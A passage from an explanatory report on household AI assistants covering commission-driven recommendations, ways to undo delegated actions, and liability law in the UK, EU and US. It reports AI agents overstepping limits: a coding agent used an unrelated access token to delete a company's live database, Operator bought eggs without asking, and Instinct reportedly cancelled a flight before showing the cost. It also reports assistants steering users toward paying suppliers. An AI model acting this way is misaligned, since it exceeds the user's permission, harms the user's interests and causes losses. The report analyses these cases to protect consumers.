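U.S. state legislators introduced more than 40 bills on surveillance and dynamic pricing in 2026, and Connecticut, Maryland and New Jersey passed laws, according to the Consumer Federation of America's *Explaining Surveillance Pricing and Other Data-Driven Pricing Practices* (2026). In August, the Federal Trade Commission published a draft policy on the subject. Its chairman warned that businesses may break the law if they don't tell consumers how they use personal data to set a price, as Novak (2026) reports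 in *Trump's FTC Wants You to Call Surveillance Pricing 'Personalized Pricing'*. He added that the agency can't ban the practice in all circumstances.

### Remedies

Asking for a neutral comparison table first is an easy defence against sponsored recommendations. Maier and colleagues found that it cut the rate of such recommendations from 46.9 to 1.0 per cent with the open-weight models, and from 53 per cent to zero with OpenAI's. A householder could ask for every tariff's annual cost and exit fee before the assistant recommends one. This doesn't help if they have told the assistant to switch tariffs without asking them and never look at the table.

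Other remedies don't depend on the householder's attention.

| Remedy | What it would reveal or prevent in the household's case | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of payments | Commission from the supplier that the assistant recommends | A one-sided question, or a better offer that arrived late |
| Duty of loyalty | Choosing a tariff £60 dearer to earn commission, even with a label | Honest mistakes, and disloyalty that nobody can prove |
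| Separating assistants from marketplaces | Favouring the provider's own energy or payment service | Commission from other companies, unless the rules also ban it |
| Independent testing | A tendency to favour suppliers that pay, across many simulated households | What happened to this household, and changes made after the test |

Disclosure is the easiest of these to require, but the e-book experiment suggests that a label alone does little. The drop from 61.2 to 55.5 per cent wasn't statistically significant. A more useful notice might state how much the company earns and what the alternative costs, such as "We earn £40 if you choose this tariff. The best one that pays us nothing costs £60 a year less." Salvi and colleagues didn't test a notice like that.

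Owens and Law argue that AI assistants should be held to the same duty of loyalty as lawyers and estate agents, whose fiduciary duties require them to put their client's interests ahead of their own. An estate agent, for example, can't represent both the buyer, who wants a low price, and the seller, who wants a high one. Similarly, an assistant booking a holiday would have to look for the cheapest suitable flight instead of the one that pays its provider most. Owens and Law expect companies to object that nobody fully understands how AI models work, but they argue that this would be a reason not to deploy the models.

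This would deal with the conflict more directly than a label, but it would be hard to enforce one decision at a time. Li describes two simulated shoppers who give the same answer to the same question and get the same recommendation. The product is the better choice for only one of them, so the conversation alone can't show whether the assistant served its user well. A strict duty could also remove the income that pays for free assistants. If providers charged everyone instead, some of the households that most need help might go without.

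Separation would remove the provider's reason to favour its own shop. Independent assistants would still need access to people's accounts, which the companies holding those accounts may refuse. Van Loo (2026) notes in *Consumer Agents* that some laws have begun to require dominant businesses to share data with third-party digital helpers. Even with access, an independent assistant could still be misled by a marketplace's labels or a supplier's carefully written page.

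Testing can reveal a bias that no single user could see. Suppose, for illustration, that commission raises a supplier's chance of being chosen from 20 to 26 per cent. A householder who switches once a year can't detect that. A tester who ran 1,000 simulated households with the commission and 1,000 without it would expect a gap of 6 percentage points, with a standard error of about 2, so chance would be an unlikely explanation. With only 50 households in each group, the standard error would be about 8 points, and the tester could easily miss the bias.

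To run that comparison, the tester needs the provider to switch the commission on and off, or at least to reveal who pays it. The test also has to cover the questions the assistant asks, because checking only the final answer would miss the kind of steering Li describes. Small technical errors can ruin the results. In Maier and colleagues' first attempt, the AI judge ran out of space before giving its verdict, and the rate of sponsored recommendations appeared to be 4.7 per cent when they expected about 65. Testers should therefore publish their code, and repeat the tests whenever a provider updates its model.

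## Whether a delegated action can be undone

Some mistakes will get past every check, so it matters how much of the damage the householder can repair. If an assistant moves the household to the wrong energy tariff, the householder may want to restore the old account settings, cancel the contract and recover the money. These steps depend on different people and have different deadlines.

| Kind of undoing | Household example | Who has to cooperate | What can prevent it |
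|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | Restoring an email folder that the assistant deleted | The company that stores the data | The recovery period has ended, or the latest backup is old |
| Legal | Withdrawing from the new energy contract | The supplier, which may have a legal duty to agree | The deadline has passed, or the law exempts that kind of contract |
| Financial | A refund, or a chargeback, in which the bank takes a card payment back from the seller | The seller or the bank | The seller contests the claim, or a fraudster has emptied the account |
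| No undo | Telling a supplier what the household earns, or missing the deadline to renew a discount | Nobody can reverse it | The supplier already knows, or the date has gone |

Money can sometimes make up for an action that can't be undone. A supplier that leaks a customer's address might pay the customer £50, but the people who read the address still know it.

Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, sort agents' actions in a similar way. Some actions, such as reading a file, change nothing. Reversible actions, such as creating a file that can then be deleted, have an exact inverse. Compensable actions, such as buying a ticket that can be cancelled for a fee, have only a partial remedy. Irreversible actions have no acceptable remedy. Zhai and colleagues conclude that "an agent's flexibility is bounded by its reversibility", because even a better model can't unsend a delivered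 email. This follows almost directly from their definitions, but in practice it means that improving the assistant is no substitute for cancellation rights and undo buttons in the services it uses.

Classifying each tool in advance by whether its actions can be undone is too simple for household use. A second email can correct a wrong meter reading, but it can't undo the disclosure of a medical letter. A contract that is easy to cancel on day 13 may be impossible to leave on day 15. Estimates such as Anthropic's, that 0.8 per cent of agents' actions appeared irreversible, therefore depend on which actions are counted as irreversible.

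### Deadlines and other people's consent

The European Union's Consumer Rights Directive of 2011 lets consumers withdraw from most online contracts within 14 days without giving a reason, and British regulations of 2013 set the same period. For goods, the period runs from delivery. For services and energy supply, it runs from the day of the agreement, and a household that asked for supply to start at once still pays for what it has used. The exceptions include food that spoils quickly and hotel rooms booked for particular dates, which people might ask an assistant to buy.

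The United States has no general cooling-off period for online shopping. The Federal Trade Commission's cooling-off rule gives buyers three business days to cancel, but it covers sales in places such as the buyer's home, not online purchases. American online shoppers mostly depend on the shop's returns policy.

Payment disputes have longer deadlines but narrower grounds. EU and UK payment rules give customers up to 13 months to report a payment they didn't authorise, though they must report it promptly once they know about it. Under the US Fair Credit Billing Act, a cardholder has 60 days from the first statement showing a charge to dispute it in writing. Card networks set their own deadlines for chargebacks. Lawmakers and networks revise these periods, so a householder should check the current deadline before relying on it.

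These protections mainly deal with fraud, billing errors and sellers who don't deliver what they promised. An assistant's mistaken purchase may be none of these, since the seller delivered what the assistant ordered and the householder handed over the card. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) points out that a bank may see what an agent spent but not what the shopper authorised. Luitel (2026), in *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*, argues that even Google's system for tracking agents' spending doesn't help when the agent buys something its user didn't approve. Bramwell (2026), in *Can You Get Your Money Back*, calls the legal protections for American consumers "murky".

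A seller can still give a refund it doesn't owe. Fortune (2026) gives the example of a loyal Gap customer whose agent buys an unwanted blazer. The customer would probably complain to Gap and expect a refund, whatever Gap's terms said about liability. Gap may agree, but an airline has less reason to refund a cheap non-refundable ticket.

### How much loss remains

The average loss that a householder doesn't recover depends on how often the assistant makes mistakes, how much is at stake, and whether the householder notices in time:

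*expected unrecovered loss = error rate × stake × (1 − chance of noticing in time × share recoverable)*

Suppose, using invented figures, that the assistant gets 2 per cent of decisions wrong and each mistake costs £300. The householder notices 60 per cent of mistakes in time and can then recover 90 per cent of the money. The expected loss is 0.02 × £300 × (1 − 0.6 × 0.9), or £2.76 per decision. If the householder noticed 90 per cent of mistakes in time, the expected loss would fall to £1.14.

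In this example, noticing more mistakes helps more than halving the error rate, which would leave a loss of £1.38. Better refunds alone achieve little. Even if the householder got a full refund for every mistake they noticed, the loss would still be £2.40, because 40 per cent of mistakes would go unnoticed.

Whether the householder catches a mistake in time depends on the deadline and on how often they check. The table keeps the same error rate, stake and recoverable share, and assumes that mistakes happen on random days and that every check finds them.

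| The householder checks | 2 days to reverse | 14 days to reverse | 60 days to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every 7 days | £4.46 | £0.60 | £0.60 |
| Every 30 days | £5.64 | £3.48 | £0.60 |
| Every 90 days | £5.88 | £5.16 | £2.40 |

A 14-day right to cancel is therefore much less useful to someone who reads only a monthly statement than to someone who checks weekly. Losses would be higher in practice, because people reviewing an agent's work miss many of its mistakes. The formula also leaves out the time spent on the phone getting the money back.

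### The same mistake in a million homes

The formula treats each household separately, but many households may use the same model. Tomašev and colleagues warn that when people delegate to too few different agents, failures become more correlated and can cascade.

Suppose a million households each delegate one decision, with the same 2 per cent error rate. If the mistakes are independent, they will affect about 20,000 households, almost always give or take a few hundred, and suppliers can staff their refund desks accordingly. But if the model misreads a supplier's new price page, it may make the same mistake in every home on the same day. If that happened once in every 50 rounds of decisions, the average error rate would still be 2 per cent.

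If 60 per cent of households noticed, the refund desks would then receive 600,000 claims at once. If they could process only 25,000 before the deadline, the expected unrecovered loss would rise from £2.76 to £5.87 per decision, almost as much as if nobody could recover anything. This is the extreme case. A real fault would probably affect only some households, because they have different contracts and give different instructions.

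Supply can also run out, as it would if a million assistants all chose a cheap tariff that has room for 50,000 homes. If they give notice to the old suppliers before the new one has accepted them, 950,000 households will need another tariff, and their old ones may have closed to new customers. A refund won't get them a place on a tariff that is full or closed. Providers could limit the damage by spreading the switches over a fortnight, so that the first complaints arrive while most households can still cancel theirs.

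### What people recovered

Reversing agents' actions is already common in business. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) cites an enterprise survey in which 79 per cent of respondents had reversed an agent's action and 42 per cent reported losing revenue because of agent failures. These figures don't show how often respondents reversed actions or how much the reversals restored, but individual cases give a better idea.

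In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental firms to manage their bookings. The company's founder, Jer Crane, described the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, and it was working in a test environment when it had a problem with its login details. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete, in nine seconds, a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the data.

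The backups Crane could see were in the same volume and disappeared with it. More than 30 hours later, Railway still couldn't say whether it could recover the data. Crane restored a three-month-old backup, then spent a day helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Meanwhile, people were arriving to collect cars from firms that had no record of them.

Railway later recovered the database. Abdelwahab writes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the customer got all its data back. Railway kept separate disaster backups off site, and the deletion had only made the ordinary backups look unavailable. The data had been recoverable throughout, but the rental firms needed it that Saturday morning and had lost a day by the time Railway restored it.

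Whether a customer could undo a deletion also depended on how it was made. Volumes deleted from Railway's dashboard could be recovered for 48 hours, but those deleted through its programming interface, which the agent used, could not. Eleven days before the PocketOS incident, another customer lost a volume through the same interface, possibly without AI involvement. In Railway's *Postgress volume lost* (2026), an employee told that customer that the deletion was permanent. Railway announced in *Undoable volume deletes* (2026), dated 1 May, that the 48-hour recovery period now covered both methods.

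In a much smaller case in February 2025, Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find the cheapest eggs he could have delivered. It bought a dozen without asking, as he describes in a column reprinted by the NZ Herald. The eggs cost $13.19, and a tip, delivery and other charges brought the total to $31.43. Fowler noticed within minutes because his card app sent an alert, but the eggs still arrived. OpenAI accepted that Operator should have asked for confirmation. The column doesn't mention a refund. An alert that arrives after a purchase helps only if the shop will still cancel the order.

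A third case is less certain because the evidence is second-hand. According to Direct Message News' *A 23-year-old's AI assistant is now seeking a valuation near Lufthansa's* (2026), a user asked the assistant Instinct for a flight's cancellation terms, and it cancelled the flight before showing what that would cost. If the report is correct, the user lost the chance to decide before getting the information they needed.

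### What an open choice is worth

Keeping a choice open has a value of its own when useful information is still arriving. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed this in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), using the choice of whether to develop a piece of wild land. Development is permanent, but people who wait can still develop the land later, once they know more about its value. Comparing only the expected benefits of the two uses makes immediate development look better than it is, even to someone who doesn't mind risk.

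The same reasoning applies to a household contract. Suppose a supplier offers a two-year fixed tariff that can't be cancelled, and next year's energy prices will be announced in a month. If prices rise, the fixed tariff will save the household £120. If they fall, it will cost an extra £100. The two outcomes are equally likely, so signing now saves £10 on average, and an assistant that looked only at the average would sign.

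Waiting costs £15, because the household spends another month on its old tariff. But it lets the householder see whether prices rise and sign only if they do, which is worth half of £120, or £60. Waiting is therefore worth £45, compared with £10 for signing now. The option value is £50, the difference between choosing after the news (£60) and choosing before it (£10). A free right to cancel within the month would also be worth £50, and the household could start on the new tariff straight away.

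Waiting gains nothing if no news is expected. It can also backfire, because suppliers are most likely to withdraw a fixed price when the market rises, which is when the household would want it. If this supplier were certain to withdraw its offer then, waiting would only lose the £15. An assistant should therefore find out how long an offer lasts and whether the contract allows cancellation before deciding that delay is safe.

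### Making actions easier to undo

Several design measures keep choices open for longer, but most of them slow the assistant down.

| Measure | How the household's assistant would use it | Cost in speed | What it can't fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft | Writes a complaint to the supplier but doesn't send it | The complaint waits until the householder reads it | A draft that the householder sends without reading |
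| Delayed execution | Announces a switch, then carries it out three days later | Correct switches wait three days as well | A deadline that passes during the delay |
| Backup | Copies the email folder before tidying it | A little time for each copy, and possibly hours to restore one | Changes since the last copy, and anything already sent |
| Compensating transaction | Cancels the new contract if a later step fails | Little unless something fails, then an extra step for each one it has to undo | Cancellation fees, or a supplier that refuses |
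| Spending held in reserve | Has the bank set £300 aside and pay the seller after three days | The seller may not send the goods until it is paid | A purchase that the household needs today |

The right delay depends on the stakes. Abdelwahab recommends roughly this principle after the PocketOS deletion: "make the destructive thing slow, make the recoverable thing fast". Suppose that a switch cannot be undone once it happens, and that each day there is a 50 per cent chance that the householder sees the notice and catches any mistake. With the earlier 2 per cent error rate, £300 stake and 90 per cent recovery, the expected loss with no delay is £6. If each day of delay costs the household £0.50 in missed savings, the total expected cost is £3.80 with one day's delay, £2.95 with two and £2.94 with four, and it is lowest with three, at about £2.78. For a £30 purchase, even one day's delay costs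 more than it saves.

Compensating transactions come from database design. Normally, a database treats a group of changes as a single transaction, so that either all take effect or none do. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) explains that this can cause severe slowdowns when a transaction takes a long time. An energy switch can take days, and no bank or supplier would hold its records open for that long. In 1987, Garcia-Molina and Salem proposed an alternative called a saga, which divides the job into small transactions that take effect immediately, each paired with an operation that undoes its effects.

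For the household, a saga might look like this:

1. The assistant signs the new energy contract. To undo this, it would cancel within the withdrawal period.
2. It sets up the new monthly payment. To undo this, it would cancel the payment instruction.
3. It gives notice to the old supplier. To undo this, it would ask the old supplier to ignore the notice, which the supplier might refuse to do.

If the third step fails, the assistant cancels the payment instruction and then the contract. The notice to the old supplier comes last because it is the hardest step to undo. An assistant that gave notice first could leave the household with no contract to return to.

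Undoing an action can also go wrong. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* criticises an earlier system, SagaLLM, for relying on a language model during recovery, because the model may invent details. The action taken to undo another can also do harm, such as cancelling the wrong contract. *Agent libOS* (2026) therefore treats it as a new action that needs separate authorisation. *POLAR* (2026) adds that earlier systems don't set out the recovery path before the agent acts, so people can check it only afterwards. A household assistant could state how to undo the action when it asks for approval, for example "You can cancel free until 14 March. After that, leaving costs £75."

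Restoring only part of a system's earlier state can be worse than restoring none of it. *Safe to Resume?* describes an agent that removes malicious code from a project, scans the project and records that it is clean. If a recovery system then restores the old project files but keeps the agent's record of the scan, the agent may release the malicious code as verified. A household assistant could similarly restore an old list of bills but keep its note that it has paid them all.

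Sometimes a person changes their mind while the assistant is still working. Zhai and colleagues propose that the assistant find the earliest step that conflicts with the new instruction and can't be exactly undone, then restart from just before it. If a householder asked for renewable electricity after a contract had been signed, the contract would be lost, but the work of reading old bills would be kept. In 1,008 test runs, this method produced results about as good as starting again and wasted less than a fourteenth as many completed steps. The tools were simulated, so the tests didn't cover what happens when a real supplier refuses a cancellation.

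Few systems offer a way to undo an agent's actions. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents that run continuously, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works. Popular tests of agents contribute to this gap because they check whether an action was correct but not whether the agent could trace and undo a wrong one.

### Rollback as a shared service

An assistant can't undo much without help from banks, shops and other companies. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2025) proposes shared rollback systems, which would include a way to void an action and a standard way to request this. Such a system could reverse payments made by a malfunctioning or hijacked agent, or withdraw a malicious message before it spread to other agents. Two users could also agree in advance to reverse a deal between their agents if an independent monitor finds that one agent manipulated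 the other.

Banks already void fraudulent payments, and social media companies take down posts. Making more of AI agents' actions reversible would have drawbacks. Online shops would find it harder to predict demand if the rate at which agents cancelled orders varied widely, and someone would have to judge requests to undo actions. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could step in where the benefits outweigh these drawbacks but businesses resist. They also recognise that some harm, such as an injury caused by a robot, can only be prevented or compensated.

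Easy reversal could make people less careful too. If someone else always pays for mistakes, providers have less reason to build good safeguards and users have less reason to check. Chan and colleagues suggest addressing this with insurance terms such as a premium or an excess (the part of each loss that the user pays). Suppose a check costs the householder £0.60 in time and halves the error rate from 2 to 1 per cent. With full refunds, checking saves the householder nothing. With an excess of £50, it saves £0.50 per decision, which is still less than the check costs. Checking is worthwhile only if the excess is more than £60.

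An excess that high would also fall on careful householders whose assistant made a mistake they couldn't have spotted. Chan and colleagues raise another possibility, making access to rollback depend on how reliable the agent is. That would put some of the pressure on the provider, which can do more than a householder to reduce the error rate.

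## Who is responsible when a delegated action goes wrong

Suppose the householder told the assistant to keep the bills low and to ask before signing anything for more than a year, but it signed a two-year energy contract without asking. The contract costs £15 a month more than the old tariff, and leaving it early costs £200. The householder notices after three payments, when the 14-day right to withdraw has expired. Staying for the full two years would cost an extra £360. Leaving now would bring the total loss to £245, including the £45 already overpaid.

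The householder could try to get out of the contract, recover the payments from the bank, or claim the £245 from the assistant's provider. Different laws govern these claims, and legislators wrote most of those laws for people who buy things themselves.

### Whether the contract binds the householder

In the United States, the main text is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which every state except New York has adopted in some form. It defines an electronic agent as a program that someone uses to start an action or respond to electronic messages without a person reviewing each step. Two such programs can form a contract even if nobody knew what the programs were doing or read the terms. The Act's official comments treat the program as a tool and its user as responsible for the results, so a user can't avoid responsibility just by showing that the assistant never asked for approval.

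The Act lets someone who makes an error while dealing with another party's program cancel the result if the program gave them no chance to correct it. They must also report the error promptly, return what they received and not have benefited from it. A householder who typed 24 months instead of 12 on a supplier's website might qualify. But here the householder's own program made the mistake, and this exception doesn't mention that case.

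The Model Law on Automated Contracting (2024), from the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL), attributes an automated system's actions to the person who uses the system to carry them out, unless the parties have agreed otherwise. However, the other party to the contract can't rely on an action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user didn't expect it. The model law has no force until a country enacts it.

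The householder would probably fail the second half of that test, because plenty of people sign two-year energy contracts and the supplier had no reason to suspect a mistake. The supplier would have had reason if the assistant had agreed to pay ten times the market price, or had signed up the same flat 40 times in an afternoon.

A contract made by software may be binding even if the price is absurd. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal considered cryptocurrency trades that programs had made at about 250 times the market rate. The court looked at what the programmer knew when writing the software, found no knowledge of a mistake, and upheld the contracts. That method suits programs that follow fixed rules, but it is harder to apply to a language model because the developer can't predict what the model will choose.

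The European Law Institute, a body of lawyers that drafts proposals for European legislation, has proposed model rules on digital assistants for consumer contracts. The rules start by attributing the assistant's actions to the consumer, but they would keep the consumer's usual legal protections in place when an assistant does the buying. They would also give the assistant's provider duties, such as letting consumers adjust how the assistant makes decisions and disclosing conflicts of interest.

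England has no equivalent statute. An AI system isn't a legal person there, so it can't be an agent in the full legal sense, as an estate agent is. A court would probably treat it as a tool and ask whether a reasonable supplier would have thought the householder meant to be bound. A reasonable supplier probably would have, because the application was complete and came from the householder's own account. The one-year limit doesn't help the householder, because the supplier never saw it. The householder would have a much better argument if the limit had been part of the permissions that the assistant presented to the supplier. Limits that the other side can read are therefore worth having for legal as well as technical reasons.

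Agency law offers useful comparisons. Kolt (2026) uses its ideas of authority, loyalty and delegation to analyse AI agents, and then examines the limits of controlling them through incentives, monitoring and enforcement. Unlike an AI assistant, a human agent who ignores a client's instructions risks losing the commission and may have to pay the client damages.

Consumer law might release the householder from the contract. In the EU and Britain, an online trader must get the consumer to acknowledge explicitly that an order means paying, usually by pressing a clearly labelled button. If the trader doesn't, the consumer isn't bound. CERRE's *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection* (2026), a paper by the law professor Christoph Busch for a European research centre, finds it unresolved whether an agent can give this acknowledgement for a consumer. If it can't, the householder could walk away from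 the contract, but so could everyone whose assistant had chosen well, which would make suppliers reluctant to deal with assistants. Busch wants lawmakers to settle first whether such contracts are valid.

### Why a company's own chatbot is different

People often cite *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024) as proof that companies are liable for their AI. Jake Moffatt needed to travel after a grandmother's death, and the airline's chatbot wrongly said that passengers could claim its bereavement discount after buying a ticket. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate entity responsible for its own actions (The AI Downside, *When an AI Tool Harms You, Who's Actually Liable?*, 2026). A tribunal in British Columbia rejected the argument, found that the airline had been careless about its chatbot's accuracy, and ordered it to pay about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

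The airline had put the chatbot on its website to deal with customers on its behalf. The household's assistant, however, acts for the customer, so the principle that people are responsible for the tools they use counts against the customer in a dispute with the supplier.

*Moffatt* would help the householder if the supplier were at fault, for example if its chatbot had told the household's assistant that there was no exit fee. The supplier could hardly blame its chatbot, but the householder would need to show that someone had reasonably relied on the statement. Moffatt had read the airline's answer and acted on it, whereas here only the assistant would have read the statement, and it isn't clear whether that is enough.

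### Whether the householder authorised the payments

Under the UK's Payment Services Regulations 2017, a payment is authorised if the customer consented to it in the way agreed with the bank. A bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment, unless the customer deliberately or through gross negligence broke the rules on keeping security details safe. The householder gave the assistant a card to pay energy bills, and it paid one, so the bank would probably treat the payment as authorised and refuse a refund.

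If the bank's app had asked the householder to confirm the first payment, the claim would be even weaker, because confirming in a hurry generally has the same legal effect as confirming after careful thought.

American rules are harsher on people who share their login details. Under Regulation E, which covers electronic transfers from bank accounts, a transfer isn't unauthorised if the customer gave the person who made it the means of access. This applies even if the person exceeds the customer's instructions, until the customer tells the bank to stop accepting that person's transfers. It isn't clear who the "person" is when the customer gives a password to software. In *Banks are locking out AI Agents and shifting the losses to customers*, the fintech writer Beliūnas (2026) describes sharing a password as a transfer of liability to the customer.

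Banks have started to act on this view. In October, IBTimes UK's *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts* (2026) reported that US banks were restricting agents because of concerns about security, unauthorised transactions and who would pay for them. A month later, Citi, PNC and Citizens told customers that they were responsible for what an outside agent did in their accounts, according to Digital Royalty's *US Banks Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026). Collins's *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers* (2026) reported that this includes losses when someone hacks the agent. A bank's notice doesn't override Regulation E, but customers can infer from it how the bank will probably respond to a claim.

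Since October 2024, UK banks have had to reimburse most people whom fraudsters trick into making a bank transfer, up to £85,000. If an assistant reads a forged bill and transfers £900, the fraudster has deceived the assistant rather than the householder, who may never have seen the bill. RUSI's *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, published on 2 December 2026, considers who should bear such a loss and concludes that regulation has yet to catch up. A bank could reasonably say that it can't judge how easily each customer's software can be deceived, but it may be the only party that can see hundreds of payments arriving in the fraudster's account.

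### What the provider owes

The only party left for the householder to pursue is the provider. The AI Downside notes that the provider's terms usually offer the assistant "as is", disclaim any warranty and cap what the company will pay. The Consumer Rights Act 2015 gives British consumers some protection against such terms. A business that supplies a service must use reasonable care and skill, and it can't exclude that duty. Courts can also refuse to enforce unfair terms. People who use a free assistant have less protection, because the Act's standards for the quality of digital content mainly cover content that the consumer has paid for.

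Reasonable care doesn't guarantee a good result. According to CMS's *UKJT consultation*, where nobody was negligent and nobody promised a particular result, the person who suffers a loss usually bears it, in this case the householder. What the provider said therefore matters a great deal. If its advertising promised that the assistant would always ask before signing a contract, the householder can rely on the broken promise without having to show how the model went wrong.

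Without such a promise, the householder would have to prove negligence. Lavy, Munden and colleagues set out how that would work in *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a statement published in July 2026 for the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group chaired by the judge Sir Geoffrey Vos. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) explains that an employer can be liable for an employee's carelessness, but a company can't be liable in the same way for its AI, because the AI isn't a person who could be at fault. The householder must therefore show that people at the provider were careless, perhaps by releasing a model they knew ignored limits.

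English courts are also reluctant to compensate purely financial loss in negligence unless the defendant took on responsibility towards the claimant. A provider that sells an assistant to manage household bills might have done so. If the provider licensed a general-purpose model from another company, that company probably wouldn't have. According to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?*, the taskforce concluded that developers of such models won't usually be liable for unforeseeable downstream harm.

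The provider could also dispute causation by arguing that the householder would have approved the contract if the assistant had asked. People often approve requests they shouldn't, so that argument could succeed.

### Defective products

Product liability looks more promising because it is strict, meaning that a person harmed by a defective product doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless. But the UK's current rules, in the Consumer Protection Act 1987, apply to tangible products. Most chatbots and other AI services probably fall outside them, according to the law firm Mills & Reeve.

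The EU has closed this gap with its new Product Liability Directive, which treats software, including AI and updates, as a product whether people download it or use it over the internet. The directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, according to Weightmans' *The Law Commission has launched its first review of product liability law*, so an assistant launched earlier will probably be covered only once it has changed substantially. Courts will be able to order companies to disclose evidence. They can also presume a defect if the claimant shows that one is likely and the case is so technical that proving it is excessively difficult. Northern Ireland is due to adopt the directive too, according to CMS's *Product Liability reform*.

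On 8 October 2026, the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, proposed similar changes. *Product liability*, its consultation paper, would define "product" to include software and AI systems, however people receive them. Where evidence is exceptionally hard to get, courts could presume a defect unless the company disproved it. The consultation closes on 14 January 2027, and the Commission expects to make final recommendations in late 2027. They would take effect only if Parliament acted on them.

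Neither reform would let the householder recover the £245. The EU directive covers death, injury, damaged property and lost personal data, but not financial loss alone. The Law Commission's main proposals would add psychiatric harm and the destruction of data to a list now limited to injury and certain damage to property.

| What the assistant does | Kind of loss | EU directive | UK law now | Law Commission's proposals |
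|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signs a costly energy contract | Money only | Not covered | Not covered | Not among the main proposals |
| Deletes ten years of family photographs | Data | Covered | Not covered | Covered |
| Turns off the heating, so the pipes burst | Property | Covered | Probably not, if the assistant is a pure software service | Covered |

The second and third rows assume that the householder can show a defect. But for an assistant that shops and manages accounts, the loss in the first row is likely to be the most common, and strict liability for software will do little to help people whose assistants simply spend too much.

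### Four scenarios with little redress

On 1 December 2025, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British think tank, published *The Regulation of Delegation*, based on a legal analysis by the law firm AWO. MLex's *UK law inadequate for protection against advanced AI assistants, study finds* (2025) reports its conclusion that the law of England and Wales offers "no meaningful protection" against harm from these assistants. The Institute defines advanced AI assistants more narrowly in one respect than Gabriel and colleagues do, because its definition covers assistants designed to take on human-like roles, such as therapist or companion. Wiggin's *Advanced AI Assistants* gives the Institute's full definition.

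In *UK Laws Do Not Provide Effective Protection From Chatbot Harms*, Institute researcher Smakman (2025) describes four realistic hypothetical cases that AWO worked through.

| Assistant | What goes wrong | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| Mental wellbeing | It seems caring but misses signs that the user is getting worse, and doesn't direct them to professional help | Psychological harm, dependence, withdrawal from other people |
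| Personal | It manages purchases and investments, and makes decisions against the user's financial interests | Lost money and less control as a consumer |
| Legal advice | Linked to a legal centre, it gives wrong advice on housing or benefits claims | Lost income or entitlements |
| Companion | It gradually reinforces one ideology, and the user's views become less tolerant | Political manipulation |

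AWO struggled to find an effective route to compensation in any of them. Smakman gives six reasons. No UK statute deals specifically with AI, so people depend on general laws, such as data protection, and on rules for particular industries. Some of the stronger protections apply only above a threshold. For example, an assistant counts as a medical device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, so the medical device rules probably don't cover one marketed for "wellbeing".

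Evidence is another obstacle. Data protection law entitles people to general information about how a company uses their data, but not to an account of how the assistant reached a particular decision. Even with that account, a claimant would have to show that the developer fell below the expected standard of care, and nobody has settled what that standard is. For instance, it isn't clear that failing to stop a legal AI assistant from inventing law would count as a breach.

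The law also relies on users to notice problems, although they adopt assistants partly so that they can pay less attention. Trusting the assistant too much may weaken a user's claim. Some harms don't fit existing law. The user whose politics shifted has no obvious claim, and the legal status of an assistant's "decision" is uncertain.

The energy contract resembles the second scenario, and several of the same obstacles apply. The householder can prove that the contract was expensive, but the records showing why the assistant ignored its limit belong to the provider. The provider can also argue that the householder should have noticed sooner because the supplier sent monthly bills.

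The person given the wrong legal advice may be slightly better off than Smakman's account suggests, because they can complain to a legal centre. The Legal Services Board's *AI tools show real promise to increase access to legal services* warns that people who use an AI legal tool directly may have neither professional oversight nor a complaints process.

### The reply that existing law is enough

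The taskforce's statement, published seven months later, reads almost like a rebuttal. It finds English law flexible enough to deal with harm from AI, mostly through contract and negligence. According to the statement, courts already handle problems in other fields that are just as severe as the difficulty of seeing inside an AI system. Where several companies' failures combined to cause one loss, a claimant may need to show only that a company materially contributed to it, a principle courts have used in industrial disease cases.

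The taskforce also accepts that a careless user can lose part of a claim. Mishcon de Reya reports the taskforce's example of someone who follows an AI-planned driving route despite knowing that it is hazardous and that a safer one exists. A court would probably reduce their damages. This only partly supports AWO's worry about reliance, because the driver knew about the danger. A householder who never opened the bills is easier to defend, though a court might still ask why they didn't.

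The two analyses conflict less than their conclusions suggest, and both can be right. The taskforce asks whether English law has principles that a court could apply, while the Institute asks whether an injured person could use them in practice. The taskforce's statement isn't binding, and the taskforce accepts that nobody appears to have applied the law of negligence to an AI failure so far, according to the Law Gazette.

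Judges can fill the gaps in the law only if people sue. Suppose, using invented figures, that a householder claims £245, spends £120 worth of time on the claim and pays a £60 court fee, which the provider repays if the householder wins. The claim is worth making only if the chance of winning is above 59 per cent. The chance could easily be lower if the legal argument is untested and the provider holds the evidence. At 30 per cent, the householder would lose £88.50 on average by claiming, so a sensible person would not claim, and no court would rule on the point.

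If the same fault had affected 100,000 homes, the total loss would be £24.5 million, which is well worth a lawsuit. But consumers in England and Wales have few ways to claim together, according to Wiggin. The Law Commission has begun to study whether to create a class action for them.

The Institute's argument is therefore more convincing for small financial losses. The taskforce's confidence is more convincing for large losses and business disputes, where someone can afford to find out what the law is. In September, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights sided with the Institute in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), calling the law "patchy and confused". It also objected that developers have too much freedom to pass liability on to the businesses that deploy their systems.

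### When the other side hasn't agreed

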